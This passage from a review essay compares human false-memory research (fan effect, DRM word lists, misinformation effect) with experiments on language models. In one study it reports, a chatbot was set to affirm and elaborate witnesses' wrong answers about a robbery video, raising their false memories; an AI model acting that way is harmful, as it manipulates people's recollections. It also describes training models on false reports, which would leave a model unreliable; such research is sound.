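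MEMIT treats part of a layer as an associative memory in which a matrix *W* turns a key *k* into a value *v*, so that *Wk* = *v*. The key stands for the subject, such as the basketball player LeBron James, and the value for what the model should recall about him. MEMIT calculates the key from the last token of his name, without using the part of the question that asks for his team or his citizenship, so both facts have almost the same key. If one is edited after the other, the second edit changes what this key retrieves and damages the first. Duan and colleagues confirmed that the keys for two facts about one subject were nearly identical, and that the first edit succeeded much less often than when the second edit concerned someone else.

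This is retroactive interference caused by a shared key, but it may be a flaw of the editing method more than a property of the model. Two related methods, ROME and PMET, had the same problem in three models. The number of facts per subject made little difference to some other methods, including fine-tuning, which changes the weights by further training on examples. However, those methods were less successful overall, so they had less room to decline.

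Researchers could settle the question by training models on invented facts, and several have already built suitable material without varying the fan. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), every invented person has four attributes, and in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), every invented place has one country. *Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) examines how models list several answers to one question from their weights. This is closer to the case of a person who has been in several places, but the number of answers is always three. *Physics of Language Models* (2024), a study of how much knowledge a model can store, has an adjustable number of attributes per name. No published experiment appears to vary fan among facts learned in ordinary training and then test the model on recombined foils.

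*The Future of Facts* (2026) trained models on sentences about invented things, such as a drug that cures an invented disease, then asked them to name the cure, confirm a correct candidate and reject a wrong one. Giving some drugs one disease and others twenty would make this a fan experiment, though it would need two comparison groups. If every fact appears equally often in training, the name of a drug with twenty diseases becomes more familiar, which could by itself produce false alarms. If every name appears equally often, each fact about that drug appears less often, which could by itself make it harder to recall.

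## False recall of related words that were never shown

People can remember words they never studied if those words fit the list they studied. In 1959 the psychologist James Deese read people lists of 12 words and asked them to recall each list straight away. Each list consisted of words that people associate with one other word, which Deese left out. 44% of people recalled "sleep" after hearing the list for it, but nobody recalled "butterfly" after hearing the list for that word.

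Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived the procedure in 1995, and psychologists now call it the Deese–Roediger–McDermott (DRM) task. Their list for "sleep" was bed, rest, awake, tired, dream, wake, snooze, blanket, doze, slumber, snore, nap, peace, yawn and drowsy. "Sleep" is the critical lure, a word that is related to every word on the list but is not shown.

The size of the effect depends on whether people have to recall the words or recognise them. In Roediger and McDermott's first experiment, people recalled 65% of the studied words and falsely recalled the lure after 40% of the lists. In their second, which used lists of 15 words, the figures were 62% and 55%. The second experiment ended with a recognition test. People had tried to recall half of the lists and had done arithmetic after the others, and the test also included words from lists they had not heard. They answered "old"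 to the following percentages of words:

| Word on the test | Lists they had recalled | Lists followed by arithmetic | Lists they had not heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary list word | 79% | 65% | 11% |
| Critical lure | 81% | 72% | 16% |

People accepted lures, the related words that were not on the lists, slightly more often than words they had heard. For the lists they had recalled, they claimed to specifically remember hearing 58% of the lures and 57% of the studied words, rather than just finding them familiar.

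Stadler, Roediger and McDermott, in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, tested 36 lists designed to produce false recall. Some lists led 60% or more of people to make the error, and others were far less effective. An explanation of false recall should also account for these differences.

### Activation and failed monitoring

In the fan effect, a concept divides its activation among many facts, whereas many words on a DRM list activate the same unlisted word. "Bed", "rest" and "tired" each activate "sleep" a little, and fifteen such words together can make it as active as a word the person heard. Roediger and McDermott developed this idea into activation-monitoring theory, which holds that the person must then decide whether "sleep" came from the list or from her own thoughts, and that she falsely recalls it when this monitoring fails.

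The theory predicts more false recall from lists whose words tend to bring the lure to mind, and Deese found a correlation of 0.87 between this tendency and the rate of false recall. The direction of the association matters. The words on the "butterfly" list were all associates of "butterfly", but they rarely made people think of it.

Monitoring should improve when people know what to watch for, and experiments in the 1990s found that warning people about the lures reduced the error without eliminating it. The activation may not require conscious thought. *Creating False Memories of Words With or Without Recognition of List Items* describes experiments that showed people words at rates from 2 seconds to 20 milliseconds per word, with or without a second memory task. People falsely recognised related words in every condition, even when they could not recognise the words on the list. If the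 error required people to think "sleep" to themselves during study, a rate of 20 milliseconds per word should have prevented it.

### Gist and verbatim traces

In Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna's fuzzy-trace theory, people simultaneously store a verbatim trace of a word's surface details, such as how it sounded, and a gist trace of meaning. "Sleep" has no verbatim trace after the list above, but it matches the gist. People accept it when they rely on gist, and can reject it when they retrieve enough verbatim detail to notice that it wasn't on the list.

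Since verbatim traces fade sooner, the theory predicts that false memories will outlast true ones. In a 1996 experiment by McDermott, people who took their first test two days after study recalled the lures more often than the studied words. The theory also predicts that young children will make fewer of these errors than adults, because they are less likely to connect the meanings of different words. Brainerd, Reyna and Stephen Ceci reviewed the evidence for this in 2008. The pattern is unusual because memory generally improves during childhood. Activation-monitoring theory can also explain it, because children have fewer and weaker associations.

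False recall from lists of similar-sounding words is harder for a theory based on meaning to explain. People who study words such as "fat", "hat" and "can" may falsely remember "cat", although the list has no common theme.

### Global matching and a worked example

Global matching, which earlier helped to explain why GPT-4.1 accepted recombined foils, assumes that people store only the words they studied. On this account, the lure feels familiar because it resembles all of those words a little, whereas a studied word matches one memory exactly and resembles the others less than the lure does. This explanation doesn't require a separate gist trace or activation of the lure during study.

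Douglas Hintzman's MINERVA 2, a computer model from 1984, shows how this works. Each studied word leaves its own trace, a row of features with the values +1 and −1, or 0 if the person failed to store the feature. The model compares a test word with every trace, cubes each similarity and adds up the results:

$$S_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j P_j T_{ij}, \qquad I = \sum_i S_i^3$$

*P<sub>j</sub>* is feature *j* of the test word, *T<sub>ij</sub>* is the same feature in trace *i*, and *N* is the number of features, leaving out any that are 0 in both. *S<sub>i</sub>* is 1 when the word and the trace match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. Cubing *S<sub>i</sub>* gives close matches much more influence than weak ones. The total, *I*, determines how familiar the test word feels.

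In an invented example, a person studies five words with ten features each. Each word differs from "sleep" in two features, and no two words differ from it in the same features.

| Word | Features | Total match, *I* |
|---|---|---|
| bed (studied) | − − + + + + + + + + | 1.03 |
| rest (studied) | + + − − + + + + + + | 1.03 |
| tired (studied) | + + + + − − + + + + | 1.03 |
| dream (studied) | + + + + + + − − + + | 1.03 |
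| snore (studied) | + + + + + + + + − − | 1.03 |
| sleep (not studied) | + + + + + + + + + + | 1.08 |
| window (not studied) | + − + − + − + − + − | 0.00 |

"Bed" matches its own trace perfectly, which contributes 1. It agrees with each of the other four traces on six features and disagrees on four, so the similarity is 0.2, which cubed is 0.008. The total is 1 + 4 × 0.008, or 1.03. "Sleep" agrees with each of the five traces on eight features and disagrees on two, so the similarity is 0.6, which cubed is 0.216. Five of these add up to 1.08. "Sleep" is slightly more familiar than any word on the list, although none of the traces is false or damaged. If the person had studied only "bed", the totals would be 1 for "bed" and 0.22 for "sleep". The model thus predicts that longer lists of related words will produce more false memories, as Kerry Robinson and Roediger found in 1997, but the other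 two theories predict this too.

The same traces can produce false recall. In MINERVA 2, a recall cue retrieves a blend of the traces it activates. If a cue such as "the last list" activates all five traces equally, the blend combines four positive values and one negative value for each feature. Every feature therefore comes out positive, which is the exact pattern of "sleep".

Poor storage increases the lure's advantage in this example. If each feature has only a 50% chance of being stored, the average total falls to 0.25 for "sleep" and 0.20 for a studied word, and the lure's advantage grows from about 5% to 26%. This may help explain why people can falsely recognise lures from lists they barely saw.

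The total match in MINERVA 2 does not explain why people claim to remember hearing the lure. The theories also make different predictions about a person who has a perfect record of the list. Under fuzzy-trace theory, consulting that record should prevent the error, and under activation-monitoring theory it should make monitoring much easier. In MINERVA 2 a perfect record doesn't help, because the decision depends on the total match. A person who instead looked for a single perfect match would accept "bed" and reject "sleep", whose best match is only 0.6. Language models are a test case, because a transformer can normally look back at every word in its context window.

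### Similarity without a memory

The simplest machine version of the task uses only word embeddings. Barman and colleagues used a text-embedding model to convert the words in 24 published DRM lists into vectors, and counted a test word as "old" if its similarity to the stored words exceeded 0.82. At this threshold, the system rejected every unrelated word but accepted 58.3% of the lures. Barman and colleagues compare this with a human rate of about 55% and conclude that false memories arise from the geometry of meaning, without adjusting any parameters.

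The two rates are not comparable. The human figure of 55% matches Roediger and McDermott's result for recall, but the embedding system performed a recognition task, for which the human figures are 72% and 81%. People also accepted 11% to 16% of words from lists they had not heard, so a threshold that rejects all unrelated words is stricter than the one people use. A fairer comparison would set the threshold so that the system accepts the same percentage of unrelated words as people do, then count the lures it accepts.

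The result also depends heavily on the threshold. Any threshold above 0.82 would also have rejected all the unrelated words, though Barman and colleagues did not choose 0.82 to match the human rate. The four lure similarities they report range from 0.819 to 0.835, so raising the threshold from 0.81 to 0.84 would change all four lures from accepted to rejected. With one lure per list, 58.3% means 14 lures out of 24, a sample small enough that chance alone could move the rate by almost 20 percentage points in either direction.

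Barman and colleagues' own figures separate the lures from the studied words, although their paper describes them as geometrically indistinguishable. In the same four lists, studied words have a similarity of 1.000 because the store contains an exact copy of each. A threshold of 0.9 would therefore accept every studied word and reject those four lures. The embeddings do show that lures are closer to their lists than unrelated words are (0.67 to 0.70 in those lists), as expected of vectors that represent meaning. They do not show that a system with an exact copy of the list must confuse lures with studied words.

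Barman and colleagues also report that lure similarity was high in all 24 lists, whereas the lists differ greatly in how often people falsely remember their lures. They could test their geometric explanation further by checking whether people most often falsely remember the lures with the highest similarities.

### Language models that can reread the list

Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a version of the 1995 recognition test, with 120 words from eight lists. The model accepted every studied word, 11.4% of the lures and 5.3% of the other unstudied words. Cao and colleagues call this highly consistent with the human effect. The direction is the same, but the gap between lures and unrelated words is 6 percentage points in the model and roughly 60 in people. The test contained only eight lures from studied lists, so the model falsely recognized fewer than one of them per test on average.

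One condition included arithmetic problems between study and test, as in the original experiment. Arithmetic prevents people from rehearsing and gives their memories time to fade, but for GPT-4.1 it only added text after a list that was still in the context window. The model again recognised every studied word. Cao and colleagues also count the accepted lures twice in their comparison with people, once as false memories and once as evidence that the model can generalise.

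The two smaller models in their study, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, rejected all eight lures. That is too few lures to prove that the models are immune, because a model that accepted 7% of lures on average would still reject all eight in more than half of such tests.

Larger tests have found the effect in some small models. de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, gave six models 12 word lists in one message and then asked about 168 words in the same conversation. They repeated this with 30 versions of the prompt and did not let the models reason step by step. The table shows how often the models wrongly accepted a word:

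| Model | Critical lures | Unstudied control words |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-9B | 20.2% | 0% |
| Gemma2-27B | 0% | 0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 6.8% | 0% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 1.1% | 0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 31.7% | 32.8% |
| Qwen2-72B | 0% | 0% |

People accept about 70% of lures from these lists, according to an earlier study cited by de Langis and colleagues. Of the models tested, only Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B showed a clear false-memory effect. Qwen2-7B made the most errors, but it accepted control words as often as lures, so relatedness was not the cause. The three larger models made almost no errors, even though the researchers had compressed their weights to 4 bits per number. Accuracy did not decline as the conversation grew longer.

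These results count against a simple global-matching account of recognition in language models, although that account seemed to fit GPT-4.1's errors with recombined foils. A foil with a large fan repeats names that appear many times in the context, whereas a lure is related to the listed words only in meaning. A transformer that compares test items with the exact words in its context could therefore accept many foils and still reject most lures.

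Familiarity with the experiment may also have affected the results, because the DRM lists are famous and a model may have learned from psychology texts that "sleep" is the missing word. Cao and colleagues also told GPT-4.1 to act as a participant in a memory experiment, which might encourage it to imitate typical human errors. New lists with less well-known lures would reduce this risk.

### Models that keep only a summary

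Some newer models combine attention with a recurrent state, a fixed-size set of numbers that the model updates as it reads each token. Attention's memory grows with the text, but the recurrent state summarises a short list or a long book in the same amount of space. In these hybrid models, researchers can remove one memory and test what the other contains.

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, let each model read a text, then deleted either the attention memory or the recurrent state before asking a question. For the DRM task they used lists of 8 to 10 related words and asked whether an exact word was in the list. They also tested words unrelated to the list, as well as lists into which they had inserted the target word. With both memories intact, none of the six models accepted any absent word. With only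 the recurrent state, they answered "yes" at the following rates:

| Model | Related word, absent | Unrelated word, absent | Word in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 87% | 10% | 98% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 89% | 1% | 93% |
| Falcon-H1-3B | 45% | 0% | 72% |
| Falcon-H1-7B | 99% | 18% | 99% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 29% | 1% | 48% |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 72% | 0% | 100% |

The first four models, which Afendulev and colleagues tested most thoroughly, accepted between 45% and 99% of the related words. The last two rows come from single runs. Qwen3.5-27B accepted the fewest related words, but it also missed half of the words in the list, so its low rate does not indicate a better memory.

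The pattern in most of these models resembles human recognition. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, accepted related words almost as often as listed words and hardly ever accepted unrelated ones. Falcon-H1-3B and Falcon-H1-34B accepted listed words nearly 30 percentage points more often than related words, which shows that the recurrent state retained some information about particular words as well as their general subject.

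With only the attention memory, three of the four main models accepted 5% or less of the related words. Falcon-H1-7B accepted 60%, but it also accepted 56% of unrelated words, so deleting the recurrent state seems to have made it answer "yes" about as readily to unrelated words as to related ones.

Afendulev and colleagues also tested whether the recurrent state combines parts of different words. For example, they might give the model a list containing "sunflower" and "moonlight", then ask whether "sunlight" was on it. Mark Reinitz and colleagues had found in 1992 that people make errors of this kind. With only its recurrent state, Qwen3.5-4B accepted 32% of such combinations, compared with 18% and 5% when the list contained only one of the two parts. The other three main models showed the same order, though Falcon-H1-7B also accepted 68% of unrelated words on this test. The result suggests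 that the state can store features of words without recording which features belong together. However, "sunlight" is also close in meaning to "moonlight", so relatedness may account for some of the errors.

### Is lossy storage the cause?

The hybrid models provide the best evidence that losing exact information leads to false recognition. With the same weights and lists, the models made no errors when they could look up individual words, but most made many errors when they could not. This fits fuzzy-trace theory, with the attention memory corresponding to verbatim traces and the recurrent state to gist. Afendulev and colleagues instead compare them to explicit and implicit memory in people.

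However, deleting one memory could itself cause some of the errors, because the model learned to use both together. In another experiment, Afendulev and colleagues avoided leaving either memory empty by combining the attention memory of one text with the recurrent state of another. The models took facts from the first text and the language of their answer from the second. They did not repeat this experiment with word lists. In such a test, a model could be given the attention memory of an unrelated list and the recurrent state of the list for "sleep", and then be asked about "sleep".

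There is less evidence that the fixed size of the recurrent state causes the loss. With only this state, the four main models never retrieved a value by its key from a small dictionary or an item by its position in a list, even when the material was shortened. Other studies have found that models with only a recurrent memory can recall at least some items. The recurrent part of a hybrid model may store few exact details because attention already handles them, whatever the size of the state.

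The error can also occur when nothing has been lost from memory. In the MINERVA 2 example, every trace was perfect, but "sleep" was still more familiar than the studied words because the model added up similarities. The embedding system also had exact copies of the studied words, and accepted lures only because its threshold was low. These systems make the error when they judge a word by its general similarity to the list, either because no exact record remains or because they don't use it.

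An experiment could test whether a recurrent model falsely recognizes "sleep" because its state runs out of space or because the similarities between "sleep" and the listed words add up. Researchers could train purely recurrent models with states of different sizes, give each one the same five words related to "sleep", and add more and more unrelated words to the list. If limited space causes the error, false recognition should become more common as the list grows, and sooner in models with smaller states. If the error comes from adding up similarities among well-preserved traces, the extra words should make little difference, because words like "window" add nothing to the total.

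## False memories from misinformation

In the DRM task, people can falsely recall "sleep" without anyone telling them it was on the list. Outside the laboratory, false details often come from someone else, such as another witness, a newspaper or a police officer who asks a leading question. The misinformation effect occurs when misleading information people encounter after an event changes what they report about it. This resembles the A-B, A-C design, with the event as the first list and the misleading statement as the second.

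### A verb and a traffic sign

Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students films of car accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other. Other versions of the question used "collided", "bumped", "hit" or "contacted". Only about nine students answered each version, and their estimates averaged just over 40 miles per hour for "smashed" and about 32 for "contacted".

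People who are unsure of a speed may simply take a hint from the wording, so this difference need not reflect a change in memory. In a second experiment, 150 students came back a week after the film and answered a question about whether they had seen any broken glass. There was none in the film. According to Pacific University's account, 32% of the people who had read "smashed" said yes, against 14% of those who had read "hit". The effect of the verb on speed estimates has proven difficult to replicate, as Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg point out in *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?*

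In *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978) tested memory for a plainly visible road sign. They showed 195 students 30 slides in which a red Datsun stops at a junction, turns right and knocks down a pedestrian. About half of the students saw a stop sign at the junction and the others saw a yield sign. The students then answered 20 questions, including whether another car had passed the Datsun while it was stopped at the stop sign. For about half of the students, this question mentioned the sign they had not seen. Twenty minutes later, they chose between two slides that differed only in the sign. When the question had mentioned the right sign, 75% chose correctly, but when it had mentioned the wrong one, only 41% did. Guessing would give 50%, so the false detail led people to choose the wrong slide more often than chance.

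The gap between 75% and 41% overstates the harm done by the misleading question, because naming the right sign also reminds people of it. In the next experiment, a third group read a question that mentioned no sign. Of the 30 people in each group, 21 chose correctly after the question naming the right sign, 19 after the neutral question and 13 after the misleading one.

Misleading questions also had more effect when they came later. In an experiment with 648 students, 46% of those who read the misleading question straight after the slides chose correctly, compared with 31.5% of those who read it just before the test. Loftus and colleagues suggest that a weaker memory is easier to alter. A late question also has the advantage of being more recent at the test, as the second list does in word-pair experiments. Students who read the false detail late were more confident in their wrong answers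 than in their right ones.

A faded memory also makes it harder to notice that a statement contradicts the event, and people who do notice are less likely to accept the statement. This suggests that people should resist obvious falsehoods. Earlier experiments found that they did, but a replication by O'Donnell and Chan, discussed in *Misinformation are people susceptible to blatant error?* (Loftus, 2025), did not find this resistance.

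### Overwritten, blocked or never formed

When a person who saw a stop sign reports a yield sign after a misleading question mentioned one, the new information may have overwritten her original memory or only blocked it. The same two explanations are possible when people forget a word pair. She may also never have stored the stop sign, in which case the question filled a gap in her memory.

To find out how many people stored the sign in memory, Loftus and colleagues had 90 other people complete a diagram of the scene right after seeing the slides. Overall, 45% drew or named the correct sign. When the diagram included a car at the junction, which directed attention there, the figure was 60% for those who had seen a stop sign and 52% for those who had seen a yield sign. Many people had therefore stored the sign, but a large group may not have.

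The researchers also checked whether people remembered the right sign but chose the wrong slide to please them. After the test, they explained that the questionnaire might have mentioned a different sign, and asked people which sign they had seen and which they had read about. Of the 17 misled people who had chosen the wrong slide, only two answered both parts correctly. Few people seem to have knowingly given a false answer, though some may have wanted to stay consistent with the slide they had just picked.

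In 1985 Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued that none of this showed that misinformation harms memory. In their version of the experiment, people saw a man with a hammer. The misled group later read about a screwdriver, and the control group read only about a tool. Suppose that 40% of each group remember the hammer. In the control group, the other 60% guess between hammer and screwdriver, so 70% answer correctly. In the misled group, half of those who don't remember the hammer might remember reading about the screwdriver and choose it. The remaining 30% guess, so 55% answer correctly. The misled group does worse even though nobody has lost a memory of the hammer. Accuracy falls further if some people remember both tools but trust the experimenter's text more than their own memory.

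McCloskey and Zaragoza therefore replaced the screwdriver in the test with a wrench, which nobody had seen or read about. On this modified test, anyone who doesn't remember the hammer has to guess, so misled people should do worse only if the false detail harmed their memory of the hammer. The table continues the example and adds a case where the false detail erases half of the memories of the hammer.

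| Group | Hammer or screwdriver | Hammer or wrench |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 70% | 70% |
| Misled, memories intact | 55% | 70% |
| Misled, half of the memories erased | 40% | 60% |

They found no difference between the groups on the modified test and concluded that misleading information leaves the original memory unharmed.

Loftus, Schooler and Wagenaar (1985), in *The Fate of Memory*, replied that the modified test is not sensitive enough. In the example, a fifth of the misled group lose their memory of the hammer, but accuracy falls by only 10 percentage points because half of those people guess correctly. Their preferred test lets people distribute points among four tools according to their confidence. William Benzing used it that year and found that misled people did worse even when the screwdriver was not an option. The effect was much smaller than on the standard test, so McCloskey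 and Zaragoza were probably right that much of the usual effect comes from people who never stored a memory of the hammer. In another experiment with the modified test, misled people were as accurate as the control group but slower, which is how a large fan usually affects memory for well-learned facts.

The reply also describes memories that seem to blend two sources. People saw a green car drive past an accident and later read that it was blue. When they picked its colour from a wheel of 30 colours, many chose a bluish green. A choice between green and an unrelated colour would not have revealed this blending. McCloskey and Zaragoza suggest that people might remember both colours and deliberately choose a compromise. The reply counters that people are strongly convinced they saw the blended colour, but this is rather weak evidence. It also concedes that nobody can rule out the possibility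 that the original memory is intact but can no longer be retrieved.

Forty years later, the question is narrower but still open. In *The misinformation effect*, Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues (2026) repeated the traffic-sign experiment online with a video made in the game Grand Theft Auto and false statements from supposed fellow witnesses. Misled people again did worse, though the effect was smaller when they could bet points on four options. The researchers then showed the misleading version before the original and found no effect. They take this as evidence that misinformation overwrites or blocks the original memory, and against the idea that people report whichever version is more active in memory. They also warn that the reversed order itself may explain the result. The reversed experiment measures proactive interference, which is often weak soon after learning, so ordinary competition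 between the two versions could also produce no effect.

*What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* combines 480 studies with 59,079 participants. Misinformation lowered accuracy by an average of 0.74 standard deviations, but the results varied so much between studies that the effect may be several related phenomena. The effect was larger in studies whose control groups remembered the event better. This counts against the view that false details only fill gaps in memory, since people with good memories have fewer gaps. However, groups that perform near chance have little accuracy to lose, which could also produce this pattern. Warnings given after the misinformation reduced the effect. A warning can hardly restore an erased memory, so at least part of the effect depends on how people judge and report what they remember.

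### Judging where a memory came from

Marcia Johnson, Shahin Hashtroudi and Stephen Lindsay set out a theory of such judgements in 1993. In their account, people infer the source of a memory from its qualities, a process called source monitoring, because memories do not usually include a record of their source. A memory of something seen tends to include more colours, positions and other details of the setting, whereas a memory of something imagined tends to include more traces of the mental effort of imagining it. People usually judge the source quickly and without noticing, but sometimes they reason about it, for instance by concluding that they must have read a name because nobody in the film spoke.

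Errors occur when memories from different sources have similar qualities. Someone who reads about a yield sign and pictures it at the junction forms a visual memory of it. She may later mistake this for a memory of the slide and report a yield sign, even if her memory of the stop sign is undamaged.

The theory predicts that people will make fewer errors when they think about sources. In a 1989 experiment, Lindsay and Johnson showed people a picture and then gave them a misleading description of it. People who only had to say whether each item had been in the picture made the usual errors. The errors disappeared when people had to say whether each item came from the picture, the text, both or neither. In 1990 Lindsay told people before the test that the text was wrong about every detail they would be tested on. They still reported details from the text when it was hard to tell apart from the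 event, which a mistake about the source can explain but a wish to agree with the experimenter cannot.

### Memories of entire events

Misleading suggestions can also be about events that never happened. In a 1995 study by Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell, people read short accounts of events from their childhood. Older relatives supplied the real ones, and the researchers added a false one about getting lost in a shopping mall. About 25% of participants came to report some memory of the false event. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reports that a larger replication by Murphy and colleagues found 35%.

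Laboratories have counted such memories in different ways. In 2017 Alan Scoboria and colleagues applied a single coding system to data from eight studies with 423 participants. They classified 30.4% of participants as having a false memory, while another 23% accepted to some degree that the suggested event had happened. The rate of false memories rose to 46.1% when the suggestion included personal details, participants had to imagine the event and there was no photograph of it.

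The measured rate of false memories can depend heavily on whether researchers distinguish remembering an event from accepting that it happened. In 2015 Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter reported that 70% of their participants had developed a false memory of committing a crime as a teenager. Three years later, Kimberley Wade, Maryanne Garry and Kathy Pezdek rescored the data with criteria that separated memory from belief, and found false memories in 26% to 30%. Many of the others had apparently come to believe they committed the crime without remembering it.

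Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin raise a related objection to the mall studies. Someone whom judges classify as having a false memory may repeat few of the suggested details, and may be describing a real occasion on which she got lost, since most children lose sight of their parents at some point. In that case, the person has attached a real experience to the wrong place or time, much as people accept a recombined foil whose parts they have studied. The memory is still false, but the person has invented much less than the headline rate suggests. A shared coding system makes studies comparable but does not solve this problem, because coders usually cannot check whether the report is based on a real event.

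### Witnesses questioned by a chatbot

Chan and colleagues tested whether a chatbot can produce the misinformation effect. Their 200 participants watched a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery. Some then answered 25 questions on a form, five of them misleading. One was about a security camera where the robbers "dropped off the car", though the robbers had arrived on foot. Others answered the same questions from a chatbot with a fixed script, or from one that used a language model to comment on each answer. A control group went straight to the memory test. The table shows the average share of the five false details that people reported.

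| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot with a language model | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The last group made the most errors and was more confident in them than the control group was in its own, both on the same day and a week later. But by then the control group's errors had nearly doubled, so the difference between the two groups fell from about 26 percentage points to 16.

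The researchers instructed the language model to agree with people and reinforce their answers. When someone agreed that there had been a car, the model told them they were right, added that the camera had probably recorded the vehicle, and praised their attention to detail. A police officer or a fixed script could have given the same feedback, so the experiment shows that confirmation and elaboration increase the effect, but it does not isolate any influence specific to language models. People also believed that they were talking to a police chatbot, and some may have deferred to it without their memories changing.

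### False statements in a model's context window

False statements can reach a language model through its context window or its training text. Bian, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Influence of External Information on Large Language Models Mirrors Social Cognitive Patterns*, compared the two in models that are now old. Their invented texts included the claim that water is highly toxic. With such texts in the prompt, ChatGPT's accuracy on direct questions such as "Is water poisonous?" fell from over 95% to 33%. On loosely related questions, such as whether life began in water, it fell to 53%. Texts styled as research papers lowered accuracy more than texts styled as Twitter posts.

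They also trained Alpaca, a small open model, on the false texts. Its accuracy was 81% without any false texts and 39% with one in the prompt. After training on 1,846 false texts, its accuracy was still 57% when the researchers trained only a small set of added weights, and 68% when they updated all the weights.

Although misinformation has a larger effect in the context window, it leaves the weights unchanged there, so the model can give its original answer again once the text is gone. This resembles McCloskey and Zaragoza's account, in which a person remembers the hammer but goes along with the experimenter's text. Training on misinformation is closer to Loftus's account, because it changes the weights that hold the original fact.

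### Training on false reports

In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained copies of a Qwen3.5 model on false reports from Facebook posts about the Australian bushfires of 2019–20, on corrected versions or on neutral text. In each case, 100 passages made up less than 2% of the training text. The posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 people for arson in New South Wales. Police had taken legal action against 183 people, but had charged only 24 over fires they allegedly lit on purpose.

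Each version went through three training runs, and each resulting model answered 12 requests for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires. Models trained on the false posts asserted arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 3 of 36 after the corrected posts and 1 of 36 after neutral text. Thirteen of the 15 assertions came in response to the ten requests that did not mention arson. The three runs on the false posts produced 5, 2 and 8 assertions, so the exact rate is uncertain.

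Only seven of the 15 answers gave the figure 183, while others gave 133, 18 or 13. Tian and Rizoiu compare this to people's gist traces, which outlast exact details. However, the posts mentioned arrests for arson, so a model could have kept those words and lost the number without storing anything like a general meaning.

New passages combined either 24 or 183 with either charges or arrests, to separate the effect of the number from that of the wording. Passages about arson arrests led to that claim in 7 of 12 answers when the number was 24 and in 8 of 12 when it was 183. Passages about charges never led to it, even with the number 183. Searching a model's answers only for the inflated number would therefore miss many of the false claims.

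Another experiment comes closer to testing whether false training overwrites a fact. Tian and Rizoiu trained eight models on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each country. Given the true and false capitals as options for completing a sentence, the models chose the false one 96% to 100% of the time. The researchers then asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether the capital of France was among four named cities, and used a fixed rule to infer from seven answers which of eight cities the model had in effect chosen. Llama-3.1-8B arrived at the true capital 88% of the time by this method, although it had chosen the false one in 99% of the direct comparisons. In Gemma-2-9B, accuracy fell further, from 88% after training on true statements to 62% after training on false ones.

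Most of these models clearly still stored the true capital, and a different kind of question could retrieve it. Psychologists look for the same evidence of blocking when they give people a better cue. This evidence is easier to get from a model, because researchers can ask the same copy hundreds of differently worded questions, and answering them doesn't change its weights.

In one model, where false capitals had replaced the true ones in the training text, further training on true statements restored the right answer in at least 96% of direct comparisons. Unexpectedly, the yes-or-no questions then led to the right city only 10.8% of the time, when chance was 12.5%. Copies that had received the same correction without the earlier false training reached 88.4%. The model arrived at the false capital on only 25 of 825 boards, so its errors differed from those of people, who often go on relying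 on a claim after they have accepted a correction. The two rounds of training had damaged the model's ability to answer the yes-or-no questions at all. When the false statements had been added next to the true ones instead of replacing them, accuracy after correction was still 82.7%.

### No witnessed event

The students in the traffic-sign experiment saw the sign before they read about it. A language model has not seen the bushfires or anything else its training text describes, so its equivalent of the original memory comes from another text. The models in the bushfire study may not have had a correct memory to disturb. At the end of training, none of them, including those trained on the corrected posts, gave 24 when asked how many people were charged. The false posts probably filled a gap, as McCloskey and Zaragoza suspected of many misled witnesses. The capitals are a better parallel,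 because the models had already learned them.

Source monitoring has no close equivalent in language models either. A witness can consider whether her memory of a sign has the detail of something she saw. A text-only model learned every fact from text, so it has no such difference in detail to help it tell events from reports of them. In the context window, the source's name appears beside the claim, and the model can look back at it. Training changes the weights to make the next token more predictable, which doesn't require recording which document a claim came from. A model may learn the source if the text names it often enough, or guess it from the style, but it may also retain only the claim. The models trained on the Facebook posts repeated the arson arrests in seven of the nine public briefings they wrote.

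## How many facts share the same weights

Most of the models trained on sentences such as "The capital of France is Berlin" still had the true capital in their weights. One set of weights can therefore hold two answers to the same question, along with answers to many others. In 1972 Teuvo Kohonen and others described a memory with this property, and theorists still use it to study how language models store facts. It is simple enough to work through by hand, and it yields a prediction for each of the human errors in the earlier sections.

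### One table for every fact

Each fact in this memory has a key *k*, the vector for its cue, and a value *v*, the vector for its answer. Both are lists of *d* numbers, scaled to have length 1. To store a fact, one multiplies every number in the value by every number in the key, which gives a table with *d* rows and *d* columns. The memory *W* is the sum of the tables for all *N* facts:

$$W = \sum_{i=1}^{N} v_i k_i^{\top}$$

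Multiplying *W* by the key of fact *j* retrieves its answer:

$$W k_j = v_j + \sum_{i \neq j} (k_i \cdot k_j)\, v_i$$

The dot product *k<sub>i</sub> · k<sub>j</sub>* measures how much two keys overlap. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. The first term on the right is the stored answer. The rest is crosstalk, made up of the answers to other facts, each weighted by the overlap between its key and the cue. The chosen answer is the candidate whose dot product with the full result is highest.

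Suppose that *d* is 2, that Poland has the key (1, 0) and the answer Warsaw (1, 0), and that France has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the answer Paris (0, 1). The keys overlap by 0.6. Adding the two tables gives

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0.6 & 0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

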